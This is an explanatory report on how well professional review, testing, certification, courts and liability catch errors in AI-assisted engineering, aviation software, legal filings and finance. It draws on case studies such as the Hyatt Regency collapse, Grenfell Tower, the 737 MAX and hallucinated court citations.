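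According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), even the original connection had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's code, yet the city had approved the plans. The contractor, the engineer and the architect then stamped the shop drawings that showed the new rods. *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016) gives the connection's strength in tests as 18,600 pounds, less than half of the 40,700 pounds the code required.

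Nobody seems to have done the calculation that would have revealed this. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), a Missouri Court of Appeals decision, says that the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, expected the steel company to design the connection. The steel company assumed Duncan had already designed it because it appeared on his drawings. When a technician asked about the change, Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept".

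The engineers had one more chance to catch the error when part of the lobby's roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid them extra to recheck the whole structure. They checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

An engineer working with AI could easily repeat the misunderstanding over who had designed the connection. A model can produce a drawing that looks finished, and the engineer may assume that the model has calculated the strength of every part shown.

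The number of approvals is also a poor guide to safety. Several people approved the Hyatt design, but none of them did an independent calculation. The city had also reviewed the version with long rods, not the one the builders put up. Bernhardt concludes that engineers should not depend on city officials to find design errors, and that shop drawing reviews and site visits are not meant to find them either. That leaves the engineering firm's own review, which is the least independent. Some officials may also be poorly qualified to find design errors, since the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2024) notes that in some places people who review engineering documents for public agencies do not need an engineering licence.

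The spare strength that codes require gives some protection against errors that everyone misses. When the walkways fell, the load on the connection was only 31% of what a connection that met the code should have withstood. A connection with half the required strength would have held, but the one that was built was too weak to carry even that load.

### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The building regulations required the outer walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the tower's walls did not comply. This requirement was about results, and it would apply in the same way to a wall designed by an AI model.

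Designers cannot fire-test each building to see whether it complies, so they rely on tests of the products they use. Arconic, which made Grenfell Tower's outer panels, had commissioned such tests, and the panels did very badly when folded into box shapes, a common way to install them. Arconic kept selling the panels and hid these results from the organisation that certified them, according to the BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*. In its 2024 report, the inquiry accused firms that made the cladding and insulation of "deliberate and sustained strategies to manipulate the testing processes". It also found that the local council's building control department had failed in its job of making sure the refurbishment followed the regulations.

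The fire tests had detected the danger, but they did not protect the residents because the company that stood to lose from the results controlled who saw them. Physical tests are a good defence against shared blind spots only if somebody independent chooses what to test and publishes the results.

An AI model that chose cladding by reading product certificates could have picked the same panels. A second model checking the choice against the same certificates would probably have agreed, even if the two models were otherwise unrelated. Rules on AI developers would do little to prevent this, because the false information comes from the manufacturer.

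### Who is responsible for a design drafted by AI?

In the Hyatt case, the judges held that an engineer who seals the plans is responsible for the whole engineering project unless the engineer expressly disclaims part of it. They rejected the defence that engineers customarily left steel companies to design some connections. Duncan and Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the plans, both lost their licences.

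Engineering bodies apply the same principle to AI. ASCE (2024) says engineers must remain responsible for a project because AI "cannot be held accountable". *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the ACEC Research Institute's report for engineering firms, also says that AI does not reduce the engineer's responsibility, according to HPAC Engineering's summary, *ACEC Research*. This responsibility gives engineers a strong reason to check a model's work, but it does not give them more time to do so or make the errors easier to see.

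In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered an invented case in which an engineer had AI software draft some plans and reviewed them only briefly. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board ruled that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to keep "responsible charge" of the work, which requires more than reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them. An engineer who uses AI has to set the constraints, question the results and understand them before accepting them.

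So the rules for engineers take account of how a design was produced, although building codes do not. If engineers followed this rule, somebody would probably do the kind of calculation that nobody did for the Hyatt. But a city official cannot tell from a seal whether the engineer spent a week or ten minutes on the drawings. The board also found no general duty to tell clients about the use of AI, so people who later rely on the design may not know that a model was involved.

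NSPE also wants people who develop AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This is a form of upstream regulation. It would be fairly easy to apply to a company that sells software for sizing beams, but much harder for the developer of a general-purpose model.

### How good is AI at structural design?

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for real buildings designed with AI. The available figures come from laboratory tests, which show what kinds of mistakes to expect but not how often they reach a building site.

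The slab in the example above comes from one of these tests, *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven leading models drawings of bridges and tunnels. The best model correctly answered more than 93% of questions about the drawings. But when it had to produce a new drawing from an old one after a change in size, it got only 48% of the altered values right, a rough figure because there were only 19 of these tasks. Still, an engineer who sees how well a model reads drawings may put too much trust in the ones it produces.

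Some mistakes are less dangerous because they are obvious. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, could write instruction files for standard engineering programs. It succeeded 18% of the time with one program and never with two others. In one of those two, small formatting errors often stopped the file from loading, which no engineer could miss. A file that runs and gives a believable answer for the wrong structure is more worrying.

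In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model design simple beams, trusses and frames, then used separate software to calculate the forces and compare the results with code limits. For example, a ten-metre beam supported at both ends could sag by no more than 40 mm. Without feedback, 56.8% of the designs met the limits. When the model was given the errors and allowed to try again, 98.6% did. The six failures in 440 runs all ended with a clear warning.

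The first figure is not a typical error rate, because the researchers set up 23 of the 44 cases to start with parts that were too small. The second may overstate how well the repairs worked, since the same software was used to guide them and to check the results. Luo and colleagues tested the software's calculations against known answers for ten standard structures, and it passed. But a fault it doesn't check for, such as a missing fire exit, would not count against a design.

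### AI in the permit office

Cities are also trying AI for plan review, and Seattle has measured its error rate. Between March and October 2025, the city tested a product called CivCheck on applications for small housing such as townhouses. The software uses AI to read the documents and fixed rules to decide whether each requirement is met. The city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* compares the software's decisions with those of city reviewers on 1,262 checks across 57 applications. They agreed on 91.7% of the checks. In 6.4%, the software passed something that a reviewer wanted corrected, and in the other 1.9% it flagged something that a reviewer approved.

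The 6.4% may make the software look better at finding faults than it is, because it is a share of all checks, including those with no fault to find. If reviewers wanted corrections in a fifth of the checks, for example, the software missed about a third of the faults. The comparison also treats the reviewers as always right, so a fault that both they and the software missed counts as agreement.

Seattle separately tested whether CivCheck could spot incomplete applications. City staff had given 90 reasons for rejecting 29 applications. CivCheck was set up to look for 55 of those reasons and found 48, which is 87% of the 55 but only 53% of all 90. It also flagged the lack of four land surveys that staff had sensibly waived. One was for a steep site where all the proposed work was inside an existing basement.

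None of this shows that AI could catch a design error like the one at the Hyatt. Only two of CivCheck's 67 compliance checks were structural, and they covered general design criteria and foundation drainage. None tested whether a connection could carry its load. Structural reviewers were also more sceptical than their colleagues about AI's ability to assess complex engineering.

Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reports that Seattle was not ready to adopt the software fully. The city's project team recommended a further trial in which applicants could choose to screen their applications for completeness before the normal review. Other cities are similarly cautious. Toronto is piloting a pre-check for some permit applications, and ASU's *Building Permit Review* describes a project in Scottsdale, Arizona, that has so far covered only plans for pools and spas.

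These tools could still improve human review by saving time. According to *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025), officials in rural and poorly funded areas struggle with manual reviews that are slow and prone to error. If AI also lets engineering firms submit more designs, the strain will grow. One Seattle reviewer said that software that catches common minor mistakes leaves more time for complicated ones. But staff also worried that reviewers might start checking only the items on the software's list, in which case the time saved would do little to improve safety.

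### When designer and reviewer use the same tools

If applicants in Seattle had used CivCheck first and fixed everything it flagged, 42 of the 90 reasons for rejection would have remained, and the city would have found none of them by running the same software. The same problem arises when an AI designer keeps revising a plan until a checking program accepts it. Any faults left are ones the program cannot detect, so the city learns almost nothing by running it again.

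A city could use different software, but it may miss the designer's errors if both programs rely on similar models to read the drawings. If the designer's model read a 12-metre beam as 6 metres long, the calculation would give a quarter of the true bending, because bending under an evenly spread load grows with the square of the beam's length. The beam could then be far too weak, even though the arithmetic was correct. If the city's model misread the drawing in the same way, its calculation would give the same wrong result. Luo and colleagues guard against such misreadings by showing the user a picture of the structure before the calculation starts. A city could also have a person measure the most important spans and enter them separately.

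Cities could also find out how many errors their reviews miss by planting known errors in old plans and giving the plans to human reviewers, to software and to both together. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) already tests AI agents on building drawings that contain planted defects. A city that included its own reviewers in such a test could see whether the software catches errors they miss, and whether they become less careful once it has approved a plan.

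## Does aviation certification catch errors in AI systems and AI-written software?

A new airliner goes through much more physical testing than a new hotel. Engineers bend its wings further than any flight should, and test pilots often fly it for thousands of hours before it carries passengers. But no amount of practical testing can show that an airliner's software is safe enough, which limits how far aviation can rely on downstream validation. Regulators therefore also look at how the manufacturer wrote the software.

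A manufacturer might put an AI model aboard the aircraft, for example to find the runway in a camera image, or use one to write ordinary flight software. Certification works much better for AI-written software than for models aboard the aircraft.

### One failure in a billion hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, expects manufacturers to work out how each system could fail and how bad the result would be. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says that each catastrophic failure condition should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and that no single failure, however unlikely, should be able to cause one.

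The number comes from work on Concorde in the 1960s, when British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit. An aircraft with 100 such failures could meet the limit for each and still crash once in 10 million hours. The FAA says that these figures are not its goals for accident rates.

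Engineers can often reach such numbers for mechanical parts by multiplying failure probabilities. If an aircraft needs only one of its two hydraulic pumps, and each pump fails independently about once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in 10 billion. The manufacturer can measure the failure rate of this type of pump by running 100 of them for a few months.

This shortcut doesn't work for software, whose faults are present from the first day rather than developing through wear, as a pump's can. A fault appears when a particular input arrives, so two computers running the same program on the same input will make the same mistake at the same moment.

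### Why can't the manufacturer just test for longer?

Suppose that a program fails at random, at an average rate of r failures per hour. The chance of seeing no failures in n hours is

e^(−r × n)

If a manufacturer tests for n hours without a failure, it can reasonably rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives r × n ≈ 3, so the highest rate that the test leaves open is

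r ≈ 3 / n

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion per hour, the manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of nonstop flying, or a thousand aircraft about 340 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives a similar calculation for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

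Butler and Finelli also considered fixing bugs as they appear and projecting the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show itself. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

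Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the computers vote, but people make similar mistakes, so the versions don't fail independently. If they did, and each failed on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict.

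Such failures can exceed the limit and still be too rare to show up in testing. If two versions failed together once every 10 million hours, the rate would be 100 times the limit, but a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But confidence then depends on whether the test equipment is trustworthy and correctly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If the engineers who build a simulator forget a type of sensor fault, running it for 3 billion hours won't show how the software handles that fault.

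### What DO-178C checks

The FAA accepts that nobody can exhaustively test a complex system, so it lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", a planned series of steps to find and correct errors in a system's requirements, design and construction. For software, the usual standard is DO-178C, which industry committees in the United States and Europe finished in 2011. It mainly covers how software is developed. The FAA describes its guidance as objectives for the development process, activities that can meet them, and evidence that the manufacturer has met them.

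The amount of work depends on what would happen if the software went wrong.

| Worst result of a failure | Limit for each failure condition, per flight hour | Usual software level | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths | 1 in a billion | A | Each condition must be shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | Every decision must go both ways |
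| Major: distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement must run |
| Minor: some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | No set amount |
| No effect on safety | None | E | No testing required |

The manufacturer has to show that it did the work required for Level A software, but nobody has to show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

One requirement might be that an alarm must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. Programmers break this down into more detailed requirements, write code for each and record the links. A reviewer can then trace the original requirement to the code and its tests, or start from a line of code and find out why it is there. *DO-178C Guidance*, published by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, explains that these records help to show that the program does nothing its requirements don't call for.

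At Level C, one test that sets off the alarm could run every statement. Level B also needs a test in which the alarm stays silent. Level A needs three tests: low with the wheels up, high with the wheels up, and low with the wheels down. Only the first should set off the alarm, and comparing it with the other two shows that height and wheel position each affect the alarm.

It is hard to say how well this works. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the position behind an earlier version of the standard was that, since nobody can prove the very low failure rate that safety requires, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers called this a caricature. Others used the same facts to defend the standard, arguing that regulators were right not to demand a proof that nobody could supply.

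In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA's Graydon and Holloway say that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether software safety standards work. The record may be due as much to backup systems, cautious design and well-trained pilots as to the standards. If so, a similar standard for AI might not produce a similar record.

### When AI writes the code

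If a language model wrote the code for the 500-foot alarm, that code would have to meet the same requirements and pass the same tests as a programmer's. The manufacturer would not normally have to qualify the model, which means showing that the model itself is reliable. Manufacturers must qualify a tool when it replaces or reduces some of the checking and nobody verifies its output. They would therefore have to qualify a model that replaced one of the reviewers, but not one that only drafted code for engineers to verify.

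This is a sensible division, and it makes AI-written flight software one of the better candidates for relying on later checks. The checks must still be independent. "Below 500 feet" could be measured from the ground or from sea level. If a model assumes sea level and writes the detailed requirements, the code and the tests on that basis, the code will pass every test with full coverage, but the alarm will never sound at Denver's airport, which is more than 5,000 feet above sea level.

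An engineer who writes the tests from the original requirement may well catch this, and so may a pilot in a simulator. DO-178C requires more independent checking at its higher levels, so that someone besides the author verifies the work. But if two engineers ask the same model to do their parts, their work is formally independent but not independent in practice.

AI might also improve checking. A supplement to DO-178C lets manufacturers use mathematical proof for some of the verification. A proof can cover every possible input, including those too rare to turn up in testing, so flight software could become safer if AI makes proofs easier to produce. But even a perfect proof shows only that the program meets its stated requirements, so it would not correct the mistake about sea level. Littlewood and Strigini also complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties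 turned out to be false.

### Why learned systems fit badly

A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image is much harder to certify. "Find the runway" is easy to write down, but engineers can't break it into smaller requirements that a reviewer could use to see what each of the network's millions of weights is for.

Measures of code coverage are also much less useful for neural networks. A typical network does the same arithmetic on every image, so testing it on a single photograph may run every statement in the program without showing how the network will perform in fog. The network's behaviour depends mainly on its training data, which DO-178C was not written to assess. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examines why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI.

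Testing can support a modest claim about such a network. By the same formula, 3 million test images without a miss would suggest that the network misses fewer than one runway in a million. But the test images have to resemble those the network will process in service, and 100 frames from one landing provide much less evidence than one frame from each of 100 landings.

The manufacturer can also make the aircraft's safety depend less on the network. For example, it could compare the network's estimate of the aircraft's position with the position from a radio landing system, and warn the pilots if the two disagree. A mistake by the network would then be less serious, so the network might need less scrutiny. The FDA's guidance treats the AI that inspects vials in much the same way. This reasoning is sound if the other check works when the network fails. But it also gives the manufacturer a reason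 to be optimistic about that check, especially if it relies on a pilot.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing made this mistake with the 737 MAX, which used no AI. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

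In October 2018, a false reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, much the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

The MCAS software did what Boeing designed it to do. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. If Boeing had rated such an activation as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prevented MCAS from relying on one sensor.

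During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials involved in approving the aircraft did not know this. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Such employees often understand an aircraft better than officials do, but their employer benefits from a quick approval. Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down the new software.

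Better code reviews would probably not have prevented the crashes. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, notes that the standard relies on a separate safety process and on the system's requirements. If that process underrates a danger, programmers can follow DO-178C faithfully and still produce unsafe software.

Congress responded with a certification reform law in 2020. The FAA carried out part of it in 2024 by issuing guidance that calls for clearer documentation of how systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond. Under the guidance, manufacturers should verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and in complex situations they may have to confirm this in a simulator. But the FAA says that nobody can yet calculate the probability of a pilot's error. A manufacturer may still assume in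 its analysis that the pilots respond correctly if the warning seems recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

### The rules for AI aboard aircraft

Regulators are starting with AI that works alongside people, so they will often face the same question about what a pilot can be expected to notice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposed rules are meant to prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and that the public had three months to comment.

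EASA says its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation sets out detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness", in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two, with the second planned for 2026.

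The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. The distinction is useful because a fixed network is at least the same product that the regulator examined.

Both agencies have worked on a joint industry standard for systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) says that their committee, formed in 2019, aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), which invited comments on a draft, calls the standard a "process standard", so the industry evidently expects to keep certifying software partly by how companies make it. EUROCAE also planned a study, due in mid-2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

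A process standard suits a manufacturer that trains its own runway network, because it can document its data and methods. A manufacturer that adapts a general-purpose model depends on the developer for this information, as drug and device companies do. Aviation already has a similar problem, because many firms modify aircraft that others built. The FAA says that if the original manufacturer won't share its safety data, the modifier might have to produce its own for the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. That is feasible for a new radio, but it would be very difficult for a large AI model if the developer kept the training data secret.

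### Cars

American carmakers do not need the government's approval before they sell a new model. They certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. The government tests some cars after they go on sale and can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. Europe, by contrast, requires approval before sale.

Software updates can now make recalls very quick once somebody has found the fault, but finding it can take years. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because its Autopilot system did too little to make drivers pay attention, and the company sent most of the cars a software update over the internet. The recall followed years of crashes and a long federal investigation.

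Cars have one advantage over aircraft in that testers can measure how safely they drive. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles of driving. By the 3/n formula, a driverless car would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover that distance in a year if each drove 25,000 miles. A regulator could therefore ask for direct evidence that the cars are safe, at least once a large trial fleet is on the road. The company would have to keep the driving software largely unchanged for that year, or show that the earlier miles were still relevant after its updates.

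## What protects people in law and finance, where no approval comes before use?

A lawyer can file a brief without anyone's approval, and a bank can usually start using a new model to judge loan applications without prior approval. The public relies instead on professional duties, firms' own controls, and the threat of penalties or lawsuits. These work fairly well against some AI errors, such as invented court cases, but poorly against bad financial advice from a chatbot.

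### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes make these up. In 2023 two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponent and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers produced copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database.

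By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The pattern is similar in Britain, where *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers.

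New cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, and thinks the total is not very high, all things considered. But the database covers only incidents that a court has discussed, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach legal databases. Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI either, so we can't tell from the fall how much more reliable each filing has become.

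In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found that ChatGPT models did not steadily become more accurate in their legal citations up to late 2025. They gave eight generations of the models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early models were false, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024 and 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. If false citations occurred independently, a brief with 15 citations would have about a 17% chance of including a false one at GPT-4o's rate and a 64% chance at GPT-5.1's. Much newer models came out in 2026, so Charlotin may still be right about the recent fall.

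### Who catches the fakes?

An opponent and a judge both have reason to read a brief before it affects the outcome. The opponent is an unusually independent checker, because finding a mistake helps to win the case. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports a trademark dispute in which opposing lawyers found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. Some judges now expect opponents to catch such errors. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases, and one judge asked the other side's lawyer why nobody had raised the problem.

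This checking takes time that somebody has to pay for. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a court that ordered the side responsible for false citations to pay the other side's costs of dealing with them, and barred it from substituting new ones. A Texas judge wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so these models may add to the work even if they make fewer mistakes.

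Some mistakes are also much harder to find than others. The table adapts a list by Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs free legal databases.

| Mistake in a brief | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Looking it up in a database |
| A real case that does not support the argument | Reading the case |
| A real case that a later court overturned | A service that tracks later decisions, usually by subscription |
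| A needless concession, or a good argument left out | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

An opponent has every reason to point out the first three. But if an AI model concedes a point the client could have disputed, the opponent benefits and will probably say nothing. The judge may not know that the client had a better argument. A client harmed this way depends almost entirely on his or her own lawyer.

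AI can help with the checking, but it also raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked models with access to legal databases to find them. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the passages it flagged contained one. False alarms would probably be more common in practice, because the researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts and errors are rarer in real briefs.

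Free American databases are incomplete, so a checker that cannot find a case may wrongly conclude that it is fake. Canada has a free database with nearly all court decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal said that checking a citation takes only "a simple search". The United States could improve this check by making its court decisions easier to find, without regulating AI models.

### When neither reader looks

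In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a woman asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce, saying that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before it went ahead without her. The court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had cited both in an earlier filing and appeared to have drafted the order too. The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The Court of Appeals of Georgia cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could. The judges suspected that AI was involved but made no finding about it.

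Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare their orders, as this judge did, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases* (2025). This makes the check much less independent, because one side's lawyer writes both the argument and the ruling that accepts it. Unless the judge reads the cited cases, an invented case can pass from the argument into the ruling.

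The same thing happened in the murder case of Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence plus 13 years and asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI to draft the briefs opposing her request and a proposed order denying it, and did not verify the citations. The trial court issued an order largely based on that draft. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the problem came up at Georgia's Supreme Court, where the chief justice told the prosecutor that at least five of the cited cases did not exist. In *Payne v. State* (2026), the court cancelled the order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. It did not ban lawyers from using AI, but it barred both sides' lawyers from drafting the new order.

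Neither appeal decided whether the woman should have won, so both women had to return to the trial court for a new decision. Someone who can't afford an appeal might never get one. People without lawyers are especially vulnerable because they often lack access to commercial legal databases and may not know that AI invents cases.

Errors in a judge's own writing, whatever their cause, are even harder to deal with, because the losing side has to find them after the ruling. In October 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled an order that had blocked a Mississippi law and gave the case to another judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the first judge's orders had cited invented parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent case.

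Courts mostly respond to false citations by punishing the person who filed them. Among the cases from January to July 2026 that Langham (2026) reviewed, judges imposed 58 fines, most often of $1,000 to $5,000, and referred 21 matters to disciplinary authorities. California's state bar and Texas have also proposed explicit duties to verify citations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). These measures make sense for lawyers, who can look up a case before citing it, but they will do less for people who don't know they need to check.

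### How banks check their own models

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay a loan. Before relying on the model, the bank should have somebody examine its data and assumptions. After making the loans, the bank should also compare the predictions with actual repayments. If the model predicted that 3% of a group would fail to repay and 6% do, the bank needs to correct the model or stop using it. Banks call this model risk management. Ankura's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* says the checkers should be objective experts with enough independence and standing to influence the result.

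These checkers usually work for the bank or are paid by it, but the bank loses money on bad loans, so it has good reason to listen to them. It has less reason to worry about good customers the model rejects. The bank never lends to those people, so it can't observe whether they would have repaid. Drug companies have a similar problem with promising molecules their models reject.

In April 2026, American regulators replaced their main guidance on how banks manage model risk. The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and control models, including those they buy, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, the agency that supervises national banks. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly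 evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A model that scores loan applications would therefore normally be included, but a chatbot that answers customers would not.

The regulators cannot enforce the guidance, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators will still act when weak controls lead to unsafe practices or violations of law. The regulators also said in April that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI the guidance leaves out.

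This leaves some of the systems that are hardest to check with the least guidance. A bank remains responsible for a model it buys, even if the developer won't share the training data. The bank can still test the model's output. If a chatbot summarises loan files, for example, staff could estimate how often it makes mistakes by comparing a random sample of its summaries with the original documents, though this would not explain why the mistakes happen.

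### Financial advice from chatbots

Many people now get financial advice from a chatbot without going through a bank or adviser. In July 2026 Sheldon Mills, an executive director at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, called for a review of whether general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating. Mills said that more than a quarter of British consumers already trust such tools for financial advice (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). Many do not realise that they lack the protections given to customers of regulated firms.

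Someone might ask a chatbot whether to move a pension, for instance, and follow a recommendation that ignores a large exit fee. A regulated adviser's customer could seek compensation for bad advice, but the chatbot's user might not be able to. The money can also move without anyone else seeing the recommendation, so there is no equivalent of the opposing lawyer.

Mills asked for a review, and the FCA has not decided to regulate models. A narrower option would be to regulate the use, by applying the rules on financial advice whenever a chatbot recommends a particular product to a particular person. Information would be hard to distinguish from advice, as it is for medical chatbots. Whether regulation applied to the model or the use would matter mainly when one firm develops the model and another builds the financial service on it.

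### When is the threat of a lawsuit enough?

The economist Steven Shavell asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when the law should make people pay for harm afterwards and when it should set rules in advance. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, so the regulator doesn't need to know which precautions those are.

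Shavell identified four factors that affect the choice between liability and regulation. Liability works better when the firm knows more about the risk than a regulator does. It works worse when the firm could not pay for the harm, because a company with $1 million has no more to lose from a $100 million accident than from a $1 million one. It also works worse when the firm may escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm appears years later, is hard to trace, or is spread thinly over many people. The fourth factor is administrative cost. Lawsuits are expensive, but they follow only some accidents, whereas a regulator also has to inspect firms that would never have harmed anyone.

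An invented example shows how much the second and third factors can matter. Suppose an AI product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm. The average harm is $10,000, so a firm that was sure to pay for all of it would spend up to that much to prevent it. But if the firm has only $1 million, and there is a one in five chance that anyone sues successfully, it expects to pay 0.001 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $200. A $500 precaution against the harm would be well worth it for the public but not for the firm.

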